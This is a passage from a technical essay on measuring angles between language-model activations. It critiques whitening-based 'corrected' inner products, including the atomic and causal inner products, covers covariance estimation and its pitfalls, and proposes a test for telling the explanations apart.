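| Euclidean | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 30° | 1.41, 1 |
| Causal | (10, 1), (1, 1) | 19° | 3, 1 |
| Atomic | (1.25, 1), (1, 1) | 90° | 0.5, 1 |
| Pullback Fisher | (1.09, 1), (1, 1) | 118° | 0.30, 1 |

Under the causal product, u and v are similar because language affects the scores of the four words three times as strongly as gender, and both vectors shift the scores towards English. Under the atomic product they are unrelated, because u adds one of each atom, v adds the first and subtracts the second, and both atoms count equally. Under the Fisher metric they are more than 90° apart, so they partly oppose each other. The model already gives English words almost all the probability, so most of the effect of u and v comes from gender, which they shift in opposite directions. At the activation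 (0, 0), the Fisher angle would be 19°, the same as the causal one.

All three corrected products are invariant under rewriting, so the choice between them depends on the question. The causal product shows whether two directions separate the vocabulary in unrelated ways, and the atomic product shows whether two activations have components in common, given how activations are distributed. The pullback Fisher metric shows whether two small changes would affect the model's next prediction in similar ways.

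## Estimating the correction from a sample of activations

Hu and colleagues estimate the atomic inner product by replacing DDᵀ, the matrix built from the unknown atoms, with an average over activations from ordinary text. This average is easy to compute, but the angles it produces depend on how often atoms occur together, whether we subtract the mean, how many activations we collect and which texts they come from.

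### The procedure

1. Choose a layer, a type of vector (such as the residual stream), the token positions to record and a corpus.
2. Run the model on the corpus and record n activations k₁, …, k_n, leaving out any text that contains the test items.
3. Compute the second-moment matrix M = (1/n) Σ k_i k_iᵀ.
4. If desired, subtract μμᵀ to get the covariance matrix C, and regularise the result, for example by adding a small multiple of the identity.
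5. Invert the matrix to get S.
6. For two held-out activations u and v, compute uᵀSv / √(uᵀSu · vᵀSv) and convert this cosine to an angle.

Hu and colleagues used 100,000 Wikipedia activations per layer and checked by hand that none overlapped with the activations of their 128 test entities. They skipped step 4 and inverted M as it was.

The editing method ROME, introduced by Meng and colleagues in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), also averages kkᵀ over Wikipedia text, but here k is an activation inside a feed-forward block. If an edit changes the block's weights by Δ, the total squared change in its outputs is Σ|Δk|², which equals the trace of Δ(Σkkᵀ)Δᵀ. The uncentred matrix is therefore the right one for limiting an edit's side effects, without the strong assumption about atoms that the atomic inner product relies on.

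Sample sizes are hard to compare because papers may count different units. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extends ROME to thousands of facts at once, gives 100,000 Wikitext samples for GPT-J. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put the number of vectors the same method uses at about 44 million per layer. Both figures can be right if each sample is a text of about 440 tokens.

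The dimension of the activations in Hu and colleagues' estimate is also uncertain. The size of their autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B suggests that they used activations from inside the feed-forward blocks, which have 9,216 coordinates, rather than from the residual stream, which has 2,304. If so, 100,000 activations amount to about 11 per dimension instead of 43.

### When the average equals DDᵀ

Write each activation as k = Da, where a holds the weights of the atoms. Then

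E[kkᵀ] = D E[aaᵀ] Dᵀ

If the middle matrix, Q, is a multiple of the identity, the average is proportional to DDᵀ, as the method requires. Q has this form exactly when all atoms have the same mean squared weight and the average product of any two different weights is zero.

Hu and colleagues also assume that weights are never negative, and the two assumptions are hard to reconcile. The average product of two non-negative weights is zero only if the two atoms never occur in the same activation. When D is invertible, the estimate is therefore exact only if every activation contains at most one atom. With more atoms than dimensions, the errors could cancel, but there is no obvious reason they should.

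When D is invertible, the estimated inner products between atoms are the entries of Q⁻¹. Suppose two atoms each have weight 1 in 10% of activations and occur together in 8%. Q then has rows (0.10, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.10), and the estimated angle between the atoms is 143° instead of 90°. Centring reduces this only to 141°. The method overestimates the angle between atoms that tend to occur together, such as those for a country and its capital.

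If atoms occur independently, the error comes entirely from not subtracting the mean. For two atoms that each occur in half of all activations, the uncentred estimate gives 120°, while the covariance matrix gives exactly 90°. The error shrinks quickly as the number of atoms grows. With 2,304 independent atoms, each present in 2% of activations, the uncentred estimate gives 90.02°.

Independent atoms are orthogonal under C⁻¹ even if their frequencies differ, but their lengths depend on frequency. An atom present with weight 1 in a share p of activations has a squared length of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for p = 0.5 and 101 for p = 0.01. Suppose two activations share an atom with p = 0.5 and each has another atom of its own with p = 0.01. They would be 60° apart if all atoms had equal length, but they are 88° apart under C⁻¹. If they instead share a rare atom and each has its own common one,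 the angle is 16°. Giving more weight to rare atoms may well be useful for search, since a shared rare topic is more informative than a shared common one. But it conflicts with the assumption of equal lengths from which Hu and colleagues derived the formula.

The autoencoders' learned atoms give an estimate of D for each layer, so one could test the assumption about the weights directly by computing DDᵀ and comparing it with E[kkᵀ] estimated from Wikipedia. The assumption would be much more plausible if the two matrices were roughly proportional.

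### With or without the mean

Since M = C + μμᵀ, the two inverses differ only in how they treat the mean:

M⁻¹ = C⁻¹ − C⁻¹μμᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + q), where q = μᵀC⁻¹μ

The number q is the squared length of the mean under C⁻¹. Under M⁻¹, this squared length is q/(1 + q), which is below 1 however far the activations lie from the origin. The average squared length of an activation in the reference sample is d, so the mean contributes almost nothing to cosines, and the average angle in that sample is near 90° whatever the activations look like.

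For the four made-up activations used earlier, the choice makes a large difference:

| Procedure | (5, 1) and (1, 1) | (5, 1) and (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | 34° | 22° |
| C⁻¹, activations not centred | 42° | 31° |
| M⁻¹, activations not centred | 87° | 74° |
| C⁻¹, activations centred | 180° | 90° |

Hu and colleagues' procedure, in the third row, widens the angles by giving very little weight to the direction of the mean. Suppose activations in 4,096 dimensions have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.2, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and vary equally in all directions around the mean. Then q is 1,024, and M⁻¹ gives the mean's direction about a thousandth of the weight of any other. This nearly removes any real differences between texts along that direction, whereas centring removes only the constant offset and keeps those differences.

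The covariance matrix C seems the better choice for the atomic inner product, because C is proportional to DDᵀ when atoms occur independently with equal variances. Applying C⁻¹ to uncentred activations would then leave most pairs at angles somewhat below 90°, as a theory of non-negative weights predicts.

### How many activations are enough

M has no inverse unless the sample contains at least d linearly independent activations. Just above that minimum, the inverse is mostly noise. For independent Gaussian activations with mean zero, the inverse of M is on average n/(n − d − 1) times the true inverse. This factor is the same in every direction, so it cancels in a cosine.

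The scatter around that average does not cancel. Even if all directions have the same true variance, the eigenvalues of M in a finite sample spread roughly from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² times that variance, so the inverse gives some directions more weight than others by chance. For two fixed, truly orthogonal vectors, the estimated cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − d). The table shows the results for d = 2,304.

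| Activations | Average inflation | Largest weight ÷ smallest | Typical error in a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 25 | about 9,600 | 5.8° |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 27 | 1.1° |
| 23,040 | 1.11 | 3.7 | 0.4° |
| 100,000 | 1.02 | 1.8 | 0.2° |

Angles between random pairs in this many dimensions vary by 1.2° around a right angle, so an error of 0.2° is negligible and one of 1.1° is tolerable for most purposes. The weights of individual directions are less reliable. At 100,000 activations they still vary by a factor of 1.8, and with 9,216 dimensions the factor would be 3.5.

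Experiments on editing fit this pattern. Gathering the full 44 million vectors takes 36 hours for GPT-J and about 40 for Llama 2 7B on one GPU, so Gupta and colleagues tried much smaller samples, measured in multiples of the dimension. Samples at the theoretical minimum reduced editing performance. Twice the minimum gave nearly the same results as the full sample in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, while Llama 2 7B did so reliably at ten times the minimum. Gupta and colleagues recommend using ten times the minimum, which is less than 0.4% of the original number of vectors. Their scores measure whether edits succeed and leave neighbouring facts alone, so they give only indirect evidence about angles.

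All these calculations assume that activations are independent, but activations from the same article are correlated. If some quantity has a correlation of r between tokens in an article, averaging it over m of those tokens is only as precise as averaging it over m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 440 tokens per article and a correlation of 0.05, each article is equivalent to about 19 independent tokens. A sample of 100,000 tokens from 227 whole articles would then be about as informative as 4,400 independent activations, which is less than twice the dimension of the small Gemma 2. Recording one token from each of 100,000 articles avoids the problem but requires processing far more text.

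Gupta and colleagues found signs of this dependence in Llama 2 7B. When they used small samples and made fewer than about ten edits at a time, the matrix they needed to invert was singular even though they had enough vectors for it to be invertible. They suggest that the activations were highly correlated. Exact duplicates can have the same effect. In GPT-J's first feed-forward block, every occurrence of "the" adds the same vector, so a sample of 16,384 tokens contains far fewer than 16,384 distinct vectors.

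A simple way to check whether a sample is large enough is to split its documents into two halves, estimate S from each, and compare the angles the two estimates give for the same held-out pairs. If the angles differ by several degrees, the sample is too small, even if it contains many activations.

### Small eigenvalues and outliers

The inverse gives the most weight to the directions in which the sample varies least, and these are the hardest to estimate. Two common remedies are shrinkage, which adds ε to every eigenvalue before inverting, and a cut-off, which ignores all directions whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold. Feucht suggests treating tiny singular values as zero, which is a cut-off. Gupta and colleagues instead added a small regularisation term to make their singular matrices invertible.

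| Variance of direction | Weight, plain inverse | Weight, ε = 0.01 | Weight, cut-off at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 | 0 |

The two remedies differ most in how they treat the directions that the plain inverse weights most heavily. Shrinkage still gives the direction with the least variance the largest weight, while the cut-off removes it completely, so that activations differing only in that direction become identical. Increasing the shrinkage parameter ε moves the angles back towards the ordinary Euclidean ones. Corrected angles are therefore hard to reproduce if a study doesn't report its value of ε or its threshold.

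Regularisation also makes the angles depend on the coordinates, which they don't with the plain inverse. When a rewriting A turns M into AMAᵀ, the regularised matrix M + εI becomes AMAᵀ + εI rather than A(M + εI)Aᵀ. This matters less in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, because rotations leave εI unchanged and an overall change of scale can be offset by rescaling ε.

Massive activations, such as those averaging 2,557 in Llama 2 7B, cause numerical problems. If two tokens in every thousand have such a value in a coordinate, that coordinate's mean square is about 13,000, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary one. If the mean square along some direction is a hundredth of the ordinary value, it is over 30 million times smaller than the largest. That ratio exceeds the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding errors could be larger than the small value itself, and accumulating M in 64-bit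 arithmetic is safer. In 16-bit arithmetic, even the square of 256 is too large to represent. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* describes collecting statistics for GPT-NeoX in 16 bits but storing them in 32.

Even with exact arithmetic, a few extreme tokens largely determine the estimated variance of the directions they occupy. If the sample includes these tokens, S gives those directions almost no weight for all other tokens, and leaving them out restores the weight. Hu and colleagues found unusually large activations in layers 30 and 31 of Llama 3.1 8B, where their autoencoders failed to train. Dividing the data by its standard deviation largely solved the problem, which suggests that the scale of the activations caused it.

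### What whitening does to the leading directions

Low-variance directions can dominate the result even when the estimate is accurate. After whitening, every direction contributes equally to the average squared length, so the k leading directions out of d contribute k/d of it. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured this effect in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors. In one version with 768 dimensions, 95 leading directions accounted for 66% of the centred image vectors' squared length before whitening and 12% afterwards.

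Whitening can hide similarities in meaning. Suppose two typical images match exactly in the 95 leading directions and are unrelated in the rest. Whitening reduces their cosine from 0.66 to 0.12, which increases the angle between them from 49° to 83°. If the leading directions hold most of an image's content, as Ahnouch and Elaachak believe, whitening makes two images with the same content look almost unrelated.

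The remaining directions contain some structure. Ahnouch and Elaachak split them into two halves and found that the squared lengths of the halves had a correlation of 0.76 across images, compared with −0.08 in artificial Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. An image's whitened length also tracked how unusual the image was, measured by its distance from its nearest neighbours. But a cosine divides out lengths, so corrected angles discard much of this information while keeping the extra weight on the low-variance directions.

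These results come from image and caption encoders, and language models may differ. A later layer could apply large weights to a low-variance direction, in which case amplifying that direction through whitening would be appropriate. Researchers could test this by deleting the low-variance directions from a model's activations and measuring how much its predictions change.

### Which text, and how to weight it

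The reference corpus determines which directions have low variance. Suppose whitening on Wikipedia gives each of 2,304 dimensions a variance of 1. After the same whitening, activations from program code have the same variances but are offset by 30 units along one direction in which Wikipedia activations varied little before whitening. The average cosine between two code activations is then 900/(900 + 2,304), or 0.28, which corresponds to 74°, while the same S gives angles near 90° for Wikipedia.

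Even similar corpora are not interchangeable for estimating the correction. Ahnouch and Elaachak cite a test in which Betser and colleagues whitened image and caption vectors from one collection of captioned photographs using statistics from another. A measure of how far individual coordinates depart from a normal distribution rose from 0.489 to 0.641, against 0.389 for exactly normal data. The increase means that the whitening did not transfer cleanly, although the measure is not an angle.

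Hu and colleagues' data contain a similar mismatch, because they took their reference activations from running text and their test activations from bare entity names. They found that in early layers of the Gemma 2 models, activations from entity names span more dimensions than those from ordinary text. The name activations may therefore have components along directions where activations from Wikipedia text have almost none, and the inverse amplifies these directions most. If those components are unrelated from one name to the next, they would push the corrected angles towards 90°. Estimating S from a separate set of entity names would remove the mismatch.

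Word frequency also matters, especially for matrices built from a vocabulary. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ordinary average over word vectors counts each word once, although "the" is more than a million times as frequent as "isotropy". Such an average mostly describes rare words. The paper instead weights each word by its frequency p(w), using the mean μ = Σ p(w)w and the covariance Σ p(w)(w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ.

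They tested this on STS-B, a benchmark that compares similarity scores for pairs of sentences to human ratings. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Treatment of word vectors | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Centring, all words equal | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Centring, weighted by frequency | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Whitening, all words equal | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Whitening, weighted by frequency | 66.9 | 66.5 |

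Centring with equal weights made both sets of vectors slightly worse, while centring with frequency weights improved them. Frequency weighting made an even larger difference to whitening. Scores improved further when Yokoi and colleagues took the frequencies from the benchmark's own sentences, which is further evidence that the reference sample should resemble the texts under study.

Hidden activations recorded at every position of a running text don't need to be weighted by word frequency, since frequent words already appear more often in the sample, so Yokoi and colleagues expect equal weights to work well for them. Frequency weighting is more relevant to the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues compute from a covariance that weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Weighting the tokens by frequency would turn that covariance into the Fisher matrix H at a point where the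 model gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. This matrix better describes how a change in the final activation affects typical predictions than the equally weighted covariance does.

### Whitening a sample with its own covariance

The reference sample must exclude the test activations because whitening a sample with its own statistics can fix the angles regardless of the texts. With d linearly independent activations in d dimensions, every pair is exactly orthogonal under M⁻¹. With one more activation than dimensions, every pair has a cosine of −1/d after centring and whitening. For 2,305 activations in 2,304 dimensions, that is an angle of 90.02°, even if half of the activations come from nearly identical texts.

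Larger samples leave the whitened activations more freedom, but whitening still fixes several averages. The whitened activations w₁, …, w_n have mean zero, the average of wwᵀ is the identity, and the average squared length is exactly d. The average of (w_i·w_j)² over all pairs, including self-pairs, is therefore also d. If the lengths are similar and n is much larger than d, the cosines must have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1/√d, like those of random directions, so neither value is evidence about the model.

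Ahnouch and Elaachak found a published result that relied on such an identity. Betser and colleagues had compared the lengths of whitened CLIP vectors with those of Gaussian vectors and reported a standard deviation of 3.94, against a theoretical value of 3.96. In-sample whitening forces the squared mean length and the variance of the lengths to add up to d. Ahnouch and Elaachak show that the theoretical value came from subtracting the observed squared mean length from d, so the two numbers would have agreed for any data. The correct Gaussian value is 0.707, less than a fifth of the observed standard deviation.

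Whitening vectors in-sample, with their own mean and covariance, can also hide real structure. When Ahnouch and Elaachak whitened one half of the image vectors with statistics from the other half, a vector's length correlated at −0.45 with its alignment to the leading direction. With in-sample whitening of the same vectors, such correlations were between 0.02 and 0.06. They therefore estimate the mean and covariance on one half, measure on the other, and run artificial data with the same mean and covariance through the same steps. Effects created by the procedure also appear in the artificial data, so only a difference between the real and artificial results can count as a finding about the model.

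## Does a 90° average after correction show anything?

The main evidence for the atomic inner product is that it moves the average angle to 90°. Hu and colleagues remeasured the angles between their 128 entity names using the inverse second-moment matrix of their Wikipedia sample. In every layer of 11 models, the distribution of new angles is centred at about 90°, with a long tail of smaller angles that they found came from closely related entities.

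They conclude that the atomic inner product captures the models' underlying geometry, and that activations are "intrinsically isotropic when measured with the appropriate metric". On this view, the small angles came from using the wrong inner product. But the correction produces an average near 90° for almost any data, so the average is weak evidence about language models. The tail of related pairs is more informative, because the correction doesn't guarantee it.

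### Why the average comes out near 90°

Let u and v be two independent activations from the distribution that supplied the reference sample, with mean μ and covariance matrix C. The correction uses M⁻¹, where M = C + μμᵀ is the second-moment matrix. Since u and v are independent, their expected corrected inner product depends only on their means:

E[uᵀM⁻¹v] = μᵀM⁻¹μ = q/(1 + q), where q = μᵀC⁻¹μ

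The expected squared length of an activation is

E[uᵀM⁻¹u] = trace(M⁻¹E[uuᵀ]) = trace(M⁻¹M) = d

The ratio of these two averages is q/((1 + q)d), which is below 1/d whatever the mean and covariance. In 2,304 dimensions, a ratio that small corresponds to an angle within 0.025° of 90°.

Suppose C is the identity matrix and μ has a squared length of 2,304. Before the correction, two activations have an expected dot product of 2,304 and an expected squared length of 4,608, so their cosine is about 0.5, an angle of about 60°. Under M⁻¹ the angle is 89.98°. Subtracting the mean and keeping the ordinary dot product gives 90°, so the new inner product has no advantage over centring in this example.

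Whitening also reduces the spread of the cosines to about 1/√d, the same as for random directions in d dimensions. Centring alone already moves the average angle to 90°, but the typical cosine is then 1/√r, where r is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. If r is 100, the angles spread by about 5.7° around 90°, compared with 1.2° after whitening in 2,304 dimensions.

The average near 90° doesn't depend on what the numbers represent. The brightness values of 2,304 pixels in photographs of a single face would also average near 90° under their own M⁻¹, if M is invertible. Hu and colleagues kept their test activations out of the reference sample, which prevents overfitting, but the derivation already assumes that u and v are new draws, so it still applies.

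The bound applies to a ratio of averages, and the average cosine can differ from that ratio if some activations are much longer than others. Suppose we add activations to the example that make up 1% of the total, are about 700 times as long as the rest, and point in random directions. They dominate M, so the correction barely reduces the weight of the shared direction, and the angle between two ordinary activations increases only from 60° to 63°. An average of 90° rules out data like this. But the massive activations in trained models lie along a few fixed directions, so they would mostly affect the weights of those directions.

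### What the published test adds

Hu and colleagues estimated M from running text but applied it to bare names, which do not come from that reference distribution. If the names have mean ν and second-moment matrix N, the ratio becomes νᵀM⁻¹ν divided by the trace of M⁻¹N, which need not be small. Suppose the names share a component with a squared length of 1,000 under M⁻¹, and each name also has its own component with a squared length of 2,304. The average corrected angle is then about 72°.

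The published result therefore shows that, under M⁻¹, whatever the names have in common is small compared with what distinguishes them. This has two possible explanations that don't require atoms. The names may share mainly the offset that Wikipedia text also has, to which M⁻¹ gives very little weight. Or they may differ from one another along directions in which Wikipedia activations hardly vary, and M⁻¹ amplifies those differences.

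The tail is harder to explain as a product of the formula. If the angles between the 8,128 distinct pairs of names followed a normal curve around 90° with a standard deviation of 1.2°, the smallest would be about 85.6°. The names in a pair with a much smaller angle must share something that the names in most pairs don't, and Hu and colleagues report that these pairs are related entities.

But they judge relatedness by inspecting the pairs rather than measuring it, so the claim is hard to compare with alternatives. Some of the pairs may be close only because their names end in the same token. The related pairs may also have had the smallest angles before the correction. If so, the correction only widened the gap between their angles and those of the other pairs, as subtracting the mean would.

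### Nonsense categories and the causal inner product

The same doubt has been raised about the causal inner product, which whitens the unembedding vectors. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used it to study 593 noun and 364 verb categories in the original Gemma 2B. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They tested the theory's prediction that a parent category's vector is at a right angle to a difference such as mammal − animal, and the measured cosines were close to 0.

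Two forum posts then applied the method to categories that should not have this structure. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reported that the orthogonality "occurs practically everywhere". A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, added theoretical arguments. One test used six emotions, each with a list of words. Another used five nonsense categories, each made up of about 100 random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". Both sets of plots looked much like those for animals, and so did plots made with random numbers in place of the trained unembedding vectors.

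To explain this, Golechha and colleagues start with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens, so whitening can make all token vectors exactly orthogonal. Suppose there are six tokens, a to f, and we invent a category "blegg" containing a, b and c, with a subcategory "lant" containing only a. In the whitened coordinates for a, b and c, the vector for blegg is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and the vector for lant is (1, 0, 0). Their difference is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), whose dot product with the blegg vector is 0, so the prediction holds exactly even though the hierarchy is meaningless.

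Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its token vectors orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that the vectors should still be approximately orthogonal after whitening, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

Park replied that the plot for emotions contained no information about the joy vector, since it showed only the plane spanned by sadness and emotions in general. Using the same word lists, Park estimated both vectors and found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and sadness − joy. The angle between sadness and joy is 77°, about ten standard deviations from the average for random directions. A positive cosine is plausible even though sadness and joy are opposites, because a text about feelings makes words of both kinds more likely.

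The 0.68 shows that near-orthogonality alone doesn't produce the predicted pattern. If two vectors p and c are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71, which is an angle of 135°. If high dimension were the only factor, we would therefore expect an angle of 135° between mammal − animal and animal, rather than 90°.

This also means that one control in the revised paper is weaker than it looks. Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revision includes one that replaces each category's parent with a random category. The resulting cosines are far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the orthogonality is not a by-product of high dimension. But a random parent would give a cosine of around −0.71 even if all the categories were exactly orthogonal.

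A more serious alternative explanation is set inclusion: every word in a category also belongs to the parent category. Park and colleagues tested this by shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which removes all meaning but keeps the word lists nested. The cosines stayed near 0. Nesting alone produces this result if each category's vector is the average of its word vectors. If the parent has N random word vectors, each with expected squared length d, their average has expected squared length d/N. Its expected dot product with the average of any subset is also d/N, so the difference between the two averages is, in expectation, orthogonal to the parent's average.

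Park and colleagues then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of the words, so the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's words. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Simple averages of random vectors would give about the same value as the shuffled ones: −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.19 for one with a third. These values are negative because the parent's squared length is now d/(0.7N), while its dot product with the child is still only d/N.

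This control shows that the words of a real category share a component, so different samples of words give nearly the same vector. But it doesn't fully rule out set inclusion. If the estimates hardly depend on which words we choose, splitting the words hardly changes them, and the nested lists can still produce the right angles. Whitening contributes to the right angles, since the cosines were not close to 0 when Park and colleagues only centred the unembedding vectors.

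The paper also reports two departures from orthogonality that are harder to obtain by construction. Park and colleagues projected words they had not used for estimation onto their category's vector, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. These words scored close to 1, but close to 0 after shuffling, a control that removes meaning. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird also had clearly positive cosines, which disappeared after shuffling.

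Even a pattern that passes all such controls can have a simple origin. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observed that two words appear near each other less often the farther apart they are in WordNet. They built word vectors by assuming that co-occurrence decays exponentially with this distance, and found that child − parent was nearly orthogonal to parent, as in Gemma. The principal directions of both sets of vectors also separated broad groups such as plants and animals before finer ones such as birds and fish. In Gemma, this ordering appeared with or without whitening, so whitening doesn't create it. Nava and Wyart conclude that the pattern need not come from a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

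### Real covariance against random directions

A matched null is a control that keeps chosen statistics of the data and randomises the structure under test. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, applied one to whitening with the unembedding vectors. They asked whether whitening helps to carry a concept direction, such as male to female, from one language to another:

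1. Compute a matrix Σ for each language, the average of wwᵀ over the unembedding vectors w of its tokens, plus 0.1 times the identity.
2. Multiply the concept vector from the source language by the source matrix Σ^(−1/2).
3. Apply the rotation that best aligns the two whitened spaces.
4. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) for the target language, and take the cosine between the result and the concept vector found directly in that language.

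The control kept the eigenvalues of Σ but replaced its eigenvectors with random perpendicular directions, using five random seeds. The tests covered the original and the control on 17 models and four language pairs, for 68 comparisons. The baseline for each was a rotation without whitening.

| Matrix | Win rate against rotation alone | Average gain in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real covariance | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
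| Random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The two do not differ significantly (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from the eigenvalues of Σ, which dampen high-variance directions, not from its particular directions.

Both versions win only about half the time, however, so there is hardly any benefit to explain. The random version also doesn't dampen the directions in which the real vectors vary most. Suppose we choose directions at random in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a metric matrix gives half of them a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 9. Two vectors 60° apart remain about 60° apart, because each vector's length is split almost evenly between the two halves. Random whitening is therefore close to no whitening, and the result suggests that real whitening made no difference on this task either.

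The added 0.1 may be part of the reason. If the eigenvalues of the unregularised matrix are much smaller than 0.1, Σ is almost a multiple of the identity and every version of the procedure reduces to a plain rotation. Repeating the test with smaller values would show whether this happened. The original causal inner product also uses a different matrix, computed over the whole vocabulary with the mean subtracted. The experiment is good evidence that this procedure has no practical advantage, but it leaves open whether whitening gives better angles between concepts within one language.

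### Concepts in low-variance directions

Acharya and colleagues noticed that concept vectors tend to lie in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little. They used 27 concepts, each defined by word pairs, and computed each concept vector as the average difference between the final-layer activations of the two words in a pair. For each concept vector, they went through the eigenvectors of Σ from highest to lowest variance until they had covered half of the vector's squared length. They then recorded the share of the total variance that those eigenvectors hold.

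A random direction reaches its halfway point after about half of the eigenvectors, which hold 76% of the variance on average. The concept vectors reached theirs at 93%. The gap was clear in 14 of the 17 models, but it vanished in two small Llama models and reversed in OLMoE:

| Model | Concept vectors | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.927 | 0.849 |
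| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |

Acharya and colleagues still count all 17 models as showing the effect, because a second measure, which they call the Gini deviation, is negative in each. It is 0 when a vector's squared length is distributed over the eigenvectors in proportion to their variance. Random directions score below 0. If the top 10% of eigenvectors hold 30% of the variance, for example, a random direction has only 10% of its squared length there. In the nine Qwen models, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.21. Scores of −0.14 in Llama 3.2 1B and −0.08 in OLMoE are therefore not good evidence of a preference for low-variance directions.

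Subtracting the activations of paired words could itself cause the effect by cancelling whatever those activations share along high-variance directions. To check this, Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis without subtraction. Features from sparse autoencoders scored −0.24 in Gemma 2 2B, −0.28 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B. The weights of linear classifiers scored −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but random directions in that model scored −0.175. The p-value presumably comes from a comparison with 0, and the advantage over random directions is only 0.01.

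Differences between the unembedding vectors of the same word pairs showed the opposite tendency. In four models they scored between +0.05 and +0.10, while random pairs of tokens scored around −0.10. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model rotates concepts into lower-variance directions as it processes text. The theory behind the causal inner product could also explain the result. It links a concept's unembedding direction b to the activation direction Γ⁻¹b, where Γ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. For example, if 90% of b's squared length lies along a direction with variance 10 and 10% along a direction with variance 1, then 92% of Γ⁻¹b's squared length lies along the direction with variance 1. If the theory is right, a concept can therefore occupy high-variance directions in one space and low-variance directions in the other without any rotation between layers.

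The directions also seem to differ in content, though only slightly. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from the top or bottom tenth of the eigenvectors. In six of eight models, the top tenth did better, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The bottom tenth did better in both Qwen 2.5 models, and in a Qwen 3 model when the text was Chinese. Classifiers that used all directions were 78–86% accurate, compared with 51–64% for either tenth, so grammatical information is spread across many directions. In a steering experiment, the high-variance part of a concept vector disrupted the output more than the low-variance part in three of five models.

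The concepts in this work are mostly simple contrasts between words, such as verb endings or male and female. Acharya and colleagues note that honesty or sarcasm might behave differently. They also compute their spectrum from the unembedding matrix, whereas the atomic inner product uses the covariance of activations. A direction with low variance in one may not have low variance in the other.

### A test that could separate the explanations

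Whitening should make related texts easier to recognise if the content they share lies in low-variance directions, and harder if it lies in high-variance directions. In the next table, related pairs match exactly in 100 of 2,304 directions and are independent in the rest, which have a variance of 1. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Variance of the 100 shared directions | Treatment | Unrelated pairs | Related pairs, on average |
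|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Centring | 90° ± 2.0° | 72° |
| 10 | Centring and whitening | 90° ± 1.2° | 87.5° |
| 0.1 | Centring | 90° ± 1.2° | 89.7° |
| 0.1 | Centring and whitening | 90° ± 1.2° | 87.5° |

Unrelated pairs average 90° in every row, yet whitening makes related pairs much harder to pick out in one case and easier in the other. A useful test should therefore compare related pairs with unrelated ones. A suitable score is the probability that a random related pair has a smaller angle than a random unrelated pair. Random guessing gives 50%, and the score doesn't change if a correction moves every angle by the same amount.

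The related pairs could be entities that WikiData links by a fact, such as a film and its director. The unrelated pairs should have the same mix of entity types and name lengths, and no pair in either group should share a last token. The mean and covariance should come from a separate set of names, with a second estimate from Wikipedia text to show how much the reference sample matters. Researchers would then calculate the score for five treatments:

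- the ordinary dot product on raw activations
- the ordinary dot product after centring
- M⁻¹ without centring, as Hu and colleagues used it
- C⁻¹ after centring
- the same eigenvalues as C⁻¹ with random eigenvectors, after centring

Without the centring control, the result of the matched-spectrum control would look like strong evidence that M's eigenvectors matter in general. In the example with a 60° average, M has one large eigenvalue, along the mean, and all its others are equal. Replacing its eigenvectors with random ones leaves the average at about 60°, while the real M⁻¹ gives 89.98°. This difference comes only from the direction of the mean, and centring removes the mean's effect without a new inner product.

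Applying the same steps to artificial Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance would show how many small angles to expect by chance, because these activations would reproduce the 90° average but not a tail of related entities. If C⁻¹ after centring scored higher than both centring alone and the version with random eigenvectors, the covariance would contain information about which entities are related. If it only matched centring alone, the mean would account for the improvement over raw activations. If it scored lower than centring alone, whitening would have hidden part of what the related entities share.

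## Do corrected inner products work better in use?

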